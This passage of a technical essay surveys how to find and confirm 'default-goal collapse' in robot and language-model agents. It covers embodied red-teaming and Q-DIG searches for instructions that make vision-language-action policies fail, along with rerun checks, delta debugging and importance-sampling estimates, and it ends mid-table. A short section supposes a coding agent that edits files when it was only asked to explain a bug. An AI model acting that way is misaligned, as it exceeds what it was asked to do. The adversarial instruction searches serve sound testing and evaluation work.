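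LIBERO-CF also records which objects the gripper touches. On average, π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of runs, more than twice its success rate, so the arm often reached the right object and then failed at the task. But a touch is weak evidence that the policy chose that object, because the gripper can touch both objects in one run. In CF-Long, π0.5 touched the named object in 51.6% of runs and the practiced one in 58.4%, so it touched both in at least 10%.

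### Could the robots have done the commanded tasks?

To test whether the practiced object was drawing the robots away, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same. Average success on the commanded tasks rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so π0.5 could do many tasks that it had failed with the object present. But removing an object also reduces clutter, and Fang and colleagues did not test removing an unrelated object instead.

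OpenVLA-OFT rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%. It may lack the skill for most of these tasks, or its default may be to go to a certain place or make a certain movement whether or not the object is there. *LIBERO-PRO* describes a policy that still carried out its grasp after the target had disappeared from the scene.

Better evidence that the skill was present comes from world action models, which are policies that learn to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. One of them, OpenWAM, completed 5.1% of the commanded tasks in LIBERO-CF. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it further to pick out the named object in the camera image, without any new demonstrations of the robot carrying out those instructions. Its success rate rose to 65.1%, so most of its earlier failures can't have come from an inability to move the arm correctly.

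### What an empty instruction reveals

Removing the instruction takes less work than writing 50 new ones, and earlier it showed that OpenVLA-OFT could still complete 69.1% of ordinary LIBERO tasks without an instruction, compared with 51.7% for π0.5 and 18.5% for π0. A tester who relied on this check would conclude that π0 depends heavily on its instruction.

The results on LIBERO-CF contradict that. When π0 received an instruction for a different task, it did the practiced one in 45.0% of runs. With no instruction, its success rate was only about 23%, even excluding the Goal suite, whose tasks share one scene. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use somewhat different scenes, but it suggests that some policies need an instruction to perform a task, while the content of the instruction has little effect on which task they perform. A low success rate without an instruction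 therefore doesn't rule out that a policy falls back on a default task.

Impossible instructions have a similar use. *InstructMove* (2026) gave π0.5 different instructions in 100 fixed scenes. The robot could find a newly named target when there was one, but it often grasped something when there was no valid target. An impossible instruction has zero regret because no agent could obey it, so it can't count as a test, but the object the robot picks is a candidate for the default.

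*LIBERO-PRO* reports that a robot told "xxx" moved almost exactly as it had for "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket." This would be strong evidence of a default goal, but the benchmark's released code had the error described earlier, which left the robot with its old instruction. If the demonstration used that code, the robot may never have received "xxx".

### Which wrong goal does the robot choose?

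The practiced-task rate in LIBERO-CF counts only the original task for the scene. Fang and colleagues' trials of π0.5 on a real arm show what this leaves out. Each scene allowed three tasks. In most scenes, the robot had 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of the other two, and they ran each instruction 10 times.

In a scene with three identical cups in a row, the robot had mostly practiced taking the middle one. It went to the middle cup in 8 of 10 runs when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. In another scene, with corn cans on the table, on a plate and in a bowl, it had mostly practiced taking the can on the table. When told to take the can in the bowl, it went to the can on the plate in 5 of 10 runs. It never went to the can on the table in the 20 runs that named one of the other cans, so counting only returns to the practiced task would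 have missed every wrong choice in this scene.

The default can also be a sequence. After practicing "Put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", π0.5 often still placed the apple first when the instruction reversed the order. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, it often placed the banana too. A list of feasible goals should therefore include different orders and earlier stopping points, as well as different objects.

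Results from other small experiments are mixed. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot trained to put fruit on a plate reached for the original fruit in all 10 runs after the instruction changed, for example from pear to peach. However, π0.5 followed valid new instructions in *InstructMove*, so its failures in LIBERO-CF are not a fixed property of the model and probably depend on the scenes and demonstrations it received there.

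Enumeration requires someone to write the list of commands, and it tests each command only in the available layouts. Ji and colleagues address the first limit with RoboTwin-IF, a program that creates several tasks for the same simulated scene, such as grasping the red cup or the green one. It also produces expert demonstrations, which prove that the tasks are achievable. For one experiment, the researchers used 515 instructions across 256 scenes. However, the program doesn't search for the tasks on which a policy does worst.

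### Embodied Red Teaming

Once the list of commands is too long to try in full, earlier results have to guide the choice of new ones. Most work on this kind of search comes from red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a system fail.

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, state the search problem as

min Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − Div({c₁, …, c_N}), with every cᵢ in FeasibleSet

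Here c₁ to c_N are instructions, R(π, cᵢ) is the robot's success rate on instruction cᵢ, and Div measures how varied the instructions are. The search looks for varied instructions on which the robot rarely succeeds. FeasibleSet limits the search to sentences that describe a given task the robot has learned and can do in the current scene.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, approximates the solution in four steps.

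1. The model receives a picture of the scene, a short label such as "open_drawer", and a request for instructions that would be hard for the robot to understand.
2. It writes five sets of instructions, and the program keeps the most varied set.
3. The robot tries every instruction in that set, and a program checks whether it completed the task.
4. The instructions that failed go into the next request as examples to imitate, and the loop repeats.

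Karnik and colleagues targeted 3D-Diffuser, a robot policy, on two simulated benchmarks. On CALVIN, they generated 10 instructions for each of 27 tasks and refined them over up to three rounds. Success fell from 90% on the benchmark's own instructions to 53% on the generated ones. On RLBench, which has 18 tasks, it fell from 79% to 3%.

The RLBench result is not evidence that the feedback loop works. That experiment did not use the loop, because the first instructions the model wrote were enough to lower the robot's success. Karnik and colleagues suspect that the robot did so badly because RLBench's training instructions come from rigid templates, while people wrote CALVIN's. On CALVIN, search caused only part of the drop. Just having a language model rephrase the original instructions lowered success to 66.9%, and refinement lowered it further with each round.

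GR-1, a second policy that was not used in the search, also succeeded significantly less often on CALVIN when given instructions chosen for making 3D-Diffuser fail. A larger policy, OpenVLA, picked up a Coke can in 76.0% of attempts with the standard instruction and 30.8% with generated ones, again without refinement.

Showing a model its earlier failures encourages it to write similar ones. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, note that generators trained by ordinary reinforcement learning also tend to settle on a few repetitive failures. Their generator uses a different training objective to produce varied instructions. These instructions lowered average success from 93.33% to 5.85% in tests on π0 and OpenVLA.

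### Q-DIG

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* introduces Q-DIG, which uses an archive to keep its instructions varied, as Q-DEG does for scenes. The archive's eight cells are styles of wording, such as slang, rare words, unnecessary adverbs and step-by-step instructions. In each round, a vision-language model rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style, the robot attempts the new instruction several times, and a language model classifies its style.

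The score is p(1 − p), the formula given earlier for layouts, so an instruction that always fails scores zero. This is meant to keep out bizarre sentences that no user would write, on the assumption that an instruction that sometimes works is within the robot's abilities.

On ten LIBERO tasks, Q-DIG filled about 97% of the cells, compared with 33% for Embodied Red Teaming and 36% for plain rephrasing. This comparison favors Q-DIG because it was the only method that aimed at those eight styles. In a more informative study, 40 participants ranked three instructions for each task by how human they seemed. Q-DIG's instructions had the best average rank, 1.67, against 2.10 for rephrasing and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming.

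Further training on the generated instructions helped, but Q-DIG's instructions did not always help the most. On a mix of original and unseen instructions, OpenVLA-OFT rose from 76.9% to 82.1% with Q-DIG's instructions and to 87.3% with those from Embodied Red Teaming. For π0.5, all three methods raised the average from about 77% to between 82% and 83%.

### Why failures on reworded instructions need not be collapse

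All of these searches look for new ways to describe the same task. Karnik and colleagues measured the diversity of their instructions and found that they were more varied in wording than the benchmark's, but not more varied in meaning.

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so an agent that has collapsed onto the practiced task still passes. A large drop in success on reworded instructions is therefore evidence that the words influence the robot, which is nearly the opposite of collapse.

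The failures often look like incompetence. In an example from Q-DIG, the robot can push a Coke can when told to "push coke can". When told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", it misses the can and pushes nothing, rather than pursuing another goal.

Some failures may even occur because the generator wrote an instruction that doesn't match the task. Karnik and colleagues list "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" among the hardest instructions, under a task called "push_into_drawer", but their discussion treats it as an instruction to open the drawer. If the list is right, a robot that followed the instruction would have failed the test.

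The Q-DIG experiments also show how different the two problems are. Q-DIG tried other LIBERO suites but excluded them because the robots solved those tasks from the images alone. This made sense for a study of wording, since wording had no effect there. But a policy that solves a task without its instruction is the best candidate for default-goal collapse, so a search for collapse should begin with the suites that Q-DIG excluded.

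One of the Q-DIG experiments may have involved the exception noted earlier, a policy with several defaults. The robot struggled to open a top drawer, which the researchers attribute to confusion between tasks with similar meanings. They left that task out of one of their comparisons. To tell whether this was a collapse, they would have had to record which drawer the robot opened.

### Searching over different tasks

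A tester can look for collapse by changing which tasks the Embodied Red Teaming loop may propose and keeping most of the loop the same. FeasibleSet should contain only tasks that are possible in the scene and that the robot has not practiced, each described in one plain sentence in the style of the training instructions. Unusual wording is then unlikely to explain a failure. This combination is an inference from the studies above, not a published method.

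The feedback must also change. Suppose a robot has practiced putting a bowl on a cabinet, and the reference solver is a script that can access the objects' positions. The search has proposed three commands.

- "Put the plate on the cabinet." The solver succeeds in 95% of runs and the robot never does. It puts the bowl on the cabinet in 90%.
- "Put the mug in the drawer." The solver succeeds in 90% of runs and the robot never does. It fumbles with the mug, and puts the bowl on the cabinet in 5%.
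- "Meticulously convey the bowl to the cabinet." The solver succeeds in 95% of runs and the robot in half of them. Otherwise it drops the bowl.

| Command | Failure rate | p(1 − p) | Regret × share of runs that end in another familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on the cabinet | **1** | 0 | **0.86** |
| Mug in the drawer | **1** | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reworded practiced task | 0.5 | **0.25** | 0 |

The failure rate doesn't distinguish the collapse from the fumbling. Q-DIG's score is highest for the reworded instruction and zero for the other two. Only the product used in earlier sections singles out the plate.

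Each request to the model that proposes commands should also include what the robot did instead. For example, the next request could contain the line "Put the plate on the cabinet: the robot moved the bowl there in 9 of 10 runs". The model can then propose specific variations, such as moving the plate somewhere else or moving another object to the cabinet. The word "failed" alone would give it much less to build on. To prevent repetition, the program can keep one archive cell for each task that the robot wrongly performs, as proposed earlier for layouts.

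The results of Chen and colleagues suggest a way to choose promising commands before running them. They studied 45 runs in which π0.5 had switched to another of ten familiar tasks, and tried to identify that task from the instruction. Comparing the words of the new instruction with those of the ten familiar ones put the correct task at the top of the ranking in 22 runs, and comparing the representations inside the network did so in 34. Picking at random would be right in 4 or 5.

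A search could therefore favor commands that closely resemble a familiar instruction but require a different action, such as "Put the plate on the cabinet" for a robot that knows "Put the bowl on the cabinet." But Chen and colleagues chose the 45 runs because the robot had switched tasks in them, so their result helps predict which default a command will trigger, not whether it will trigger one.

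### Goal generators from curriculum learning

Curriculum learning, which gives an agent training tasks in a useful order, already uses programs that propose goals automatically. Three well-known methods work as follows.

- *Automatic goal generation* trains a generator to propose goals that the agent currently reaches sometimes but not always, for example in 10% to 90% of attempts.
- *Adversarially motivated goals* come from a teacher network. The teacher earns a reward if the agent reaches the proposed goal but takes more than a set number of steps, and it loses reward if the agent gets there sooner or not at all.
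- In *asymmetric self-play*, one agent moves through the environment, and a second agent must then reach the state where the first one stopped. The first agent earns more the longer the second takes compared with itself.

The first two methods look for goals of middling difficulty, because an agent learns little from a goal it always reaches or never reaches. Suppose the maze agent always reaches the ball, never reaches the key even from one step away, and reaches the box half the time because the corridor is long. Both methods would propose the box and drop the key as too hard, although a random walk would often find the key. A collapsed agent's success depends on which goal the command names, whereas a lost agent's depends on how difficult the goal is, so the easiest goals can be the most revealing.

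Asymmetric self-play is better suited to searching for collapse. The proposing agent first reaches the goal itself, which proves that the goal is reachable, at least in a deterministic environment. Its reward falls as its own route gets longer, so it does best by proposing simple goals with short routes that the other agent fails to reach. A tester could freeze the agent under test and train only the proposer.

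Two weaknesses remain. The proposer receives the same reward whether the agent under test gets lost or goes to the ball, so the tester has to check where the agent went. The proposer, like the antagonist in PAIRED, also needs different training from the agent under test, or it may never propose the key.

### Searching commands and layouts together

Searching over commands alone can miss a partly collapsed agent, which may fail only on certain combinations of command and layout. For example, an agent told to get the key might do so only when the key is visible from the starting cell, and otherwise go to the ball. If the key is visible in the practiced layout, commanding "key" there would not reveal the failure. Moving the walls while the command stays "ball" would not reveal it either, so the search has to change both the command and the layout.

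Searching over instructions as well as layouts multiplies the number of runs. Zhao and colleagues used 3,200 runs per method to try 800 layouts with fixed instructions. If each scene allowed 11 new commands, trying all of them in 800 layouts with four runs each would take 35,200 runs, not counting the solver's runs. Testing instructions alone already takes many runs. The Q-DIG researchers could do only 3 to 12 rounds of search because the robot has to attempt every instruction several times.

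Searching in stages can save runs. The tester first runs each of the 11 commands 20 times in the practiced layout, which takes 220 runs. The tester then splits the remaining 2,980 runs of Zhao and colleagues' budget among the three highest-scoring commands, enough for about 248 layouts each. But the first stage discards commands that fail only in unusual layouts, like "key" in the example above. Setting aside part of the budget for random pairs of command and layout reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

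A statistical model can also predict the results of tests that nobody has run. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, fit such a model to the results so far and use it to choose the next experiment. They found that similarity between two task descriptions helps predict how a policy's results on those tasks are related. In a search for collapse, similar wording could make the model's predictions wrong, since a robot may succeed at "put the bowl on the cabinet" and fail at "put the plate on the cabinet", or the reverse. Predicting which task the robot will perform would work better than predicting whether it will succeed.

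*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that choosing tests in this way took at least 20–40% fewer trials than random testing to describe a policy's performance accurately. A reduction of that size would still leave about 21,000 to 28,000 of the 35,200 runs. The reduction could be larger or smaller for an adversarial search, which aims to find the worst cases rather than describe overall performance.

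Anwar and colleagues note that changing the task on a physical robot can mean rearranging objects or even switching robots, and that someone has to reset the scene by hand before each trial. Changing only the instruction adds almost no work beyond the run itself. It therefore makes sense to try many commands in each arrangement before moving anything, and to let a program that accounts for the work involved decide when a new arrangement is worthwhile.

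### Agents that work in text

The same search could be applied to language-model agents, which receive goals in words and act by writing text or using software. For example, if a coding agent was trained mostly on tasks that end in a repaired program, the tester could tell it to explain a bug without changing any files and record whether it edits the code anyway.

Goals are easy to vary for language-model agents that work on code, and the contents of the project would correspond to the layout of a robot's environment. If an agent is asked to explain a program but edits it instead, the reference solver could be another agent that gives the explanation without changing any files. The tester would again have to determine whether the first agent fell back on repairing programs or misread the request. Results from robots don't indicate how often either would happen, because language-model agents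 are trained so differently.

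## Checking that a found failure is a default-goal collapse

A search produces a list of tests on which the agent did badly. In some the agent was only unlucky, in others no agent could have reached the commanded goal, and in others the agent got lost. Five checks distinguish default-goal collapse from these cases.

1. Run the agent again on the same test with fresh random seeds.
2. Run the reference solver on the test to confirm that the commanded goal was reachable.
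3. Command the default goal in the same layout.
4. Remove the default goal's object and repeat the original command.
5. Compare which goal the agent reached in each of these runs.

Reruns come first because they usually remove the most candidates. Researchers have used each check separately, but using all five on search results is a proposal rather than a published procedure.

### Failures selected by chance

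Suppose a search tries 800 tests with four runs each, and the agent's true failure rate is 30% on every one of them. The probability of at least three failures in four runs is

4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.084

The agent will therefore fail at least three times on about 67 tests. Their average recorded failure rate is 77%, so they look like strong finds, although they are no harder than the other 733.

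Fresh runs correct this. If the tester runs each of the 67 tests 20 more times, the average failure rate falls back to about 30%, or 6 failures in 20. A test with a true failure rate of 30% has a 0.5% chance of producing 12 or more failures in 20 runs, so if the tester requires 12, probably none of the 67 will meet that threshold. The new estimate must exclude the original four runs, because the tests were selected for their results in those runs. Pooling them with four fresh runs would still give an average of about 54%.

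The seeds should change everything that varies by chance, including the agent's sampling of actions and small differences in starting position. Repeating an old seed is not a substitute and may not even give the same result. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially unstable because of unintended randomness in the simulator.

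The problem is worse in a quality-diversity archive, where a test keeps its cell until another one scores higher. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that such archives fill up with solutions that got one lucky evaluation. They run every stored solution many more times, 512 in their experiments, and build a "corrected archive" from the typical results, in which a solution can change cells. Their solutions are robot controllers, but the same correction applies to tests. A test may sit in the cell for "box" because the agent happened to go to the green box in two of four runs, when it belongs in the cell for "ball".

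Suppose a tester must decide how to divide 3,200 runs, the budget in the study by Zhao and colleagues, between searching for failures and rerunning them. Suppose also that the agent fails 90% of the time on 2% of all tests and 30% of the time on the rest, and the tester wants to find the 2%.

| Plan | Tests tried | Strong failures kept | Ordinary tests kept by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs per test, keep those with 3 or more failures | 800 | 15 | 66 |
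| 20 runs per test, keep those with 12 or more failures | 160 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 runs per test, then 20 fresh runs for those with 3 or more failures, keep those with 12 or more | 400 | 8 | 0 |

The two-stage plan uses about 2,400 runs, because only about 40 of the 400 tests reach the second stage. The remaining 800 runs are enough for about 100 on each of the eight finds in the other checks. A tester can save more runs by stopping early when a candidate does badly in its first few fresh runs.

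A cutoff of 12 failures suits a search for strong failures, but the tester should also keep the records that fall below it. In software testing, *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study of Google's Chromium project in which ignoring every failure of an unstable test would have missed 76% of the true faults. An agent that goes straight to the ball in 6 of 20 fresh runs under the command "key" has a real but partial weakness.

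### Ruling out other explanations

Tests B and C from the earlier score comparison show how the remaining checks work. Both use the command "key". Suppose the tester makes 20 runs for each check and gets these results.

| Check | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, command "key" | 2 key, 1 ball, 17 neither | 4 key, 15 ball, 1 neither |
| Solver, command "key" | 18 key | 19 key |
| Agent, command "ball" | 9 ball, 11 neither | 20 ball |
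| Agent, command "key", ball removed | 2 key, 18 neither | 17 key, 3 neither |
| Conclusion | capability failure | default-goal collapse |

The solver's runs show that the test can be passed. The tester should use the same layout and starting positions, and confirm that the agent received the intended command, given the error in LIBERO-PRO's released code.

Commanding the suspected default goal shows how the agent behaves when that goal is correct. In test C the agent reaches the ball every time, so it can navigate this layout. In test B it often gets lost on the way to the ball too, which suggests that it has trouble navigating the corridors. If the agent goes to the key under the command "ball" and to the ball under the command "key", it responds to both commands but has swapped their meanings, so the ball is not a default.

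Fang and colleagues made a similar comparison with π0.5, recording where the robot grasped in 50 runs. With the practiced instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the practiced object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the newly named object and the practiced one. With no instruction, they again centered on the practiced object.

Removing the ball tests whether the ball was drawing the agent away from the key. In test C, the agent takes the key in 17 of 20 runs once the ball is gone, so it already had the skill. If it had walked to the empty cell where the ball used to be, its default would be a location rather than the ball. If it had gone to the green box, it would have a second default. The tester should also remove the box instead of the ball, to check whether the agent does better just because the scene is less cluttered.

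Replacing the named object is sometimes more informative than removing it. Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same, put a different object where π0.5 had been trained to pick up the named one, and then shifted that object by 10 cm. In all nine runs, the arm went to the shifted object and picked it up. Its default was to take whatever was near the trained location, rather than to repeat fixed coordinates or look for the named object.

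### What robots did instead: 381 probes

Chen and colleagues made the most thorough record of which goal a robot reached, using 381 probes of π0.5. Each probe changed the instruction or scene of a practiced task according to fixed rules. An annotator watched each run and compared it with the practiced task, the task the change called for, and the other tasks in the training data.

The robot did the practiced task in 200 runs, another familiar task in 59, and a mixture of familiar tasks in 5. Chen and colleagues call these 264 runs (69%) retrieval-like. In 101 runs (27%), the robot did what the change required, at least approximately. In the remaining 16 (4%), it produced no coherent trajectory. They label these 16 runs "collapse", which means nearly the opposite of default-goal collapse.

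The total understates the problem because it includes two rules under which familiar behavior can still be correct. One shifts the target by 10 cm, and the other rewords the description of its location. Without these two rules, 291 probes remain, and 87% of those are retrieval-like.

The kind of change affected which familiar task the robot did. The table shows six of the rules, with the mixed runs left out.

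| Suite and change | Runs | Practiced task | Another familiar task | Task required | No coherent trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks share a scene: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| All tasks share a scene: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| All tasks share a scene: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| All tasks share a scene: several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
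| Instructions identify a bowl by location: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks with several steps: one target replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

These labels depend on human judgment, so a second annotator independently labeled 117 of the runs. The two agreed on whether a run was retrieval-like in 91% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most runs are retrieval-like and two people guessing at the same rates would agree about 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

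κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.61 for the seven detailed labels, which separate clear from approximate matches, so the finding that the robot fell back on something familiar is more reliable than the exact label of each run.

Chen and colleagues also compared the recorded paths of the arm and the objects in each run with every training demonstration to find the closest match. In 87 of 99 usable runs from the suite where all tasks share a scene, the closest demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named. Testers with thousands of runs can't watch them all, but they could use an automatic comparison like this to sort the failures and have people check a sample and the unclear cases.

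The same probes on GR00T-N1.7, a vision-language-action model with a different design, gave 73% retrieval-like runs, 14% that met the changed requirement and 13% without a coherent trajectory. So the fallback is not unique to π0.5. But GR00T-N1.7 produced incoherent runs three times as often as π0.5, mostly in the suite with the shared scene, where they made up 27.5% of its runs.

### More than one default

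A simple explanation of these failures is that the robot ignores the instruction and acts on what it sees. There is evidence for this in *LangForce* (2026), where a model trained and tested without instructions completed 44.6% of runs across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them.

Chen and colleagues object that this doesn't fit their results. A robot that ignored language would do the same thing in the same scene whatever the instruction. When they changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 did a different familiar task in 21 of 30 runs. The instruction did affect the choice of task, but the robot chose the wrong one. They describe this with an idealized lookup:

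k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j))

Here ℓ is the new instruction, ℓ_1, ℓ_2, … are the training instructions, f turns an instruction into an internal representation, and d measures the distance between representations. The robot does the task whose training instruction is nearest to the new one, and uses the camera only to guide the movement. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) likewise suggests that training may teach a robot to use language mainly as a task identifier, because the instruction stays the same throughout a demonstration while the robot's actions change.

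The two explanations may each be right in different scenes. In the suite of multi-step tasks, the scene nearly identifies the task, and π0.5 did the practiced task in 56 of 72 runs and another familiar task in only 2. In the suite where tasks share a scene, the scene can't identify the task, and π0.5 did the practiced task in 55 of 120 runs and another familiar task in 44.

A tester should therefore run the command and removal checks on the object the agent reached in the fresh runs on that particular test, which may not be the most frequent goal in training. If the agent goes to the ball under "key" and to the box under "coin", removing the ball won't help explain the second failure. Reporting a single default for the agent would also be wrong.

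A word can also trigger a movement rather than a task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests that recombine colors and positions from training. GR00T-N1.6 followed every instruction that named a position but only 5% of those that named a color, because it had linked "red" to moving down. π0.5 did no better than chance and often stopped early. The paper attributes this to the word and the image triggering opposite movements, which canceled out. If that is right, some runs without a coherent trajectory come from a conflict between a familiar behavior and the scene, so a tester shouldn't assume that a stalled run is due to a lack of skill.

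### Interventions on internal states

Recordings show which task a robot did, but not where in the network that task was determined. In π0.5, one part of the network processes the images and the instruction, and another part uses the resulting internal state to generate movements. During normal runs, Chen and colleagues replaced that state at every step with the state computed from the instruction and opening image of a different task.

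The test covered 50 pairs of tasks, with four runs each. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 control runs that kept the original state. With GR00T-N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200 runs and again in none of the controls. The robots completed the original task in every control run and in no run after the replacement.

These results support the view that the wrong task is already present in the state that guides the arm, rather than arising from clumsy execution. But no robot completed the substituted task, probably because the substituted state came from a fixed opening image and didn't update as the arm moved. The state also contained visual information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the instruction's effect. In all 50 pairs, π0.5 moved the arm further toward the other object than in the control runs, but the arm ended nearer to that object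 in all four runs for only 25 pairs, and in none of the four for 21.

A smaller experiment kept the image fixed and, for a single step, changed only the instruction used to compute the state. The change in planned movement aligned better with the substituted task's demonstrations than with those of other tasks. The average cosine similarity was 0.44 for the substituted task and 0.18 for the others, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

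These tests require access to the network's internals, and a tester doesn't need them to classify a failure, because default-goal collapse is defined by behavior. They are more useful for deciding what to repair. For example, if replacing the internal state redirects the arm, practice at grasping is unlikely to help.

### Shrinking a failing test

A confirmed failure case may still contain dozens of details that have nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging, a method from software engineering, removes them automatically. It splits the failing input into parts, tests each part alone, then tests the input with each part removed, and keeps any smaller version that still fails. If no smaller version fails, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any one of the remaining elements makes the failure disappear.

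In the earlier example of a maze with 40 walls, suppose one wall causes the failure by hiding the key from the starting cell. Removing walls one at a time takes about 40 trials. Repeatedly halving the set takes at most 12, since six halvings reduce 40 walls to one and each requires trying at most two halves.

The method assumes that one run shows whether a smaller test still fails, which is untrue of most learned agents. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) adapted the method to an elevator system and a small rover that drives around a track in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Their basic version makes the following changes.

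- It groups the failures of the original test and picks the most common kind, so that the search doesn't drift from one failure to another.
- It runs each smaller test 30 times.
- It uses statistical tests to compare how often the failure occurs and how similar it is to the original.

For the maze, the condition to preserve is that the agent goes to the ball in a distinguishing test. If the condition were only that the agent fails, the reduction could end with a maze in which the agent gets lost.

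Running each of 12 trials 30 times takes 360 runs per failure found. A faster version by Valle and colleagues runs each smaller test once and continues if the failure looks like the original. It does the 30 runs only when the failure seems to have disappeared, or at the end to confirm the result. If the confirmation fails, it goes back to an earlier test. Its median running time was lower in all nine scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

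The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that long runs accumulate random variation unrelated to the fault. Shortening tests could plausibly make default-goal collapse easier to reproduce too, but this is untested.

A tester can shorten a test by starting it nearer to the failure. For the maze agent, this means starting it at successive points along its recorded path. If it goes to the key from every cell beyond a certain junction and to the ball from every cell before that junction, the wrong choice happens there. In robot scenes, where there are no walls to remove, the tester can instead reset the changed settings, such as lighting and camera position, to their training values, half of them at a time.

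### Grouping duplicates

Shrinking often reduces failures that look different to the same test. Suppose a search returns 100 confirmed collapses. After shrinking, 90 have a ball in plain view and a key around a corner, 8 have the key in view but farther away than the ball, and in 2 the agent goes to the box. The tester should report three weaknesses, with one reduced example of each. Otherwise a developer might work only on the first and overlook the box.

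A reasonable rule is to group two finds together if they share the commanded goal, the goal the agent reached and the reduced layout, ignoring differences such as a mirrored maze. When the agent's default is a place, the tester also has to decide which end points count as the same, and an automatic method can get this wrong. For the rover, Valle and colleagues found that K-means, a common clustering method, split failures that varied by only about 5 cm into three groups. A method that models each group as a bell-shaped distribution correctly treated them as one.

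Grouping failures only by what the agent did can merge separate weaknesses. Chen and colleagues repeated some of their probes after training π0.5 on additional scenes in which the same instruction required different movements. Before this training, the robot usually did the practiced task whether the instruction named a new destination or a new object, so a tester might have counted one weakness. Afterward, it did the practiced task in 3 of 30 runs with a new destination, down from 29, but in 21 of 30 runs with a new object, down from 22. The new scenes varied where destinations were, but every instruction in that suite named the same black bowl. Chen and colleagues also changed which parts of the network they trained, so the added scenes may not explain the whole change. Still, the two failures responded so differently that they belong in separate groups. The tester could have separated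 them in advance by recording which word of the instruction had changed.

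## Estimating how often the found failures would occur

A tester who has confirmed and grouped the failures knows what the agent does wrong, but not how often it would do so in use. The failure rate in the search doesn't measure this, because the search favors tests on which the agent fails. Suppose half of a search's tests are distinguishing and the maze agent fails on 80% of those. The search then records a 40% failure rate, whether distinguishing cases make up one in a hundred of those the agent meets in use or one in a million.

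Tests that favor risky cases can greatly overstate how often failures occur. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot on ground with bumps and dips, favoring shapes that a learned predictor rated as risky. The robot failed in at least 681 of about 120,000 runs, or 0.57%. After correcting for the choice of terrain, they estimated a failure rate of 0.036%, about a sixteenth as high.

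### Why random testing takes so many runs

The direct way to measure the rate is to draw tests as often as they would occur in use and count the failures. If the agent fails at a rate ε, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε)

With n = 1/ε runs, this chance is still 37%. It falls to 5% at about 3/ε runs, so a tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below ε needs about 3/ε runs without a single failure. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose self-driving car must not cause more than one crash in 100 million miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to gain reasonable confidence, and by the formula about 300 million. (Their appendix puts the chance of missing every failure in 2/ε runs above 50%, but the formula gives 13.5%.)

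Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than ruling one out. The relative error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. He et al. calculate that their walking robot would need about 280,000 random runs to fail about 100 times.

### Weighting the failures that a search finds

Importance sampling lets the tester choose difficult tests and correct for the choice afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability that test x occurs in use, and f\*(x) the probability that the agent fails on it. The failure rate in use is

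μ = Σₓ p(x) f\*(x)

The tester draws n tests from another distribution q, called the proposal, and runs the agent once on each. Let cᵢ be 1 if the agent fails on test xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The weight of a test is p/q, its probability in use divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal draws a test 50 times as often as it would occur in use, a failure on that test counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

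The estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals μ on average over many repetitions. The proposal draws x with probability q(x), the agent then fails with probability f\*(x), and the failure counts p(x)/q(x). The expected value of one term is therefore

Σₓ q(x) · f\*(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σₓ p(x) f\*(x) = μ

The q(x) cancels, so the proposal affects only the precision of the estimate, provided that q(x) > 0 wherever p(x)f\*(x) > 0. If the proposal can never draw a test on which the agent can fail, the sum omits that test's term and the estimate is too low.

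Suppose 1% of the tests that arise in use are distinguishing, and the agent fails on 80% of those and none of the rest. Its true failure rate is then 0.8%. The search draws distinguishing tests half the time, and within each group it draws tests in the same proportions as in use.

| Tests | Share in use | Share in the search | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
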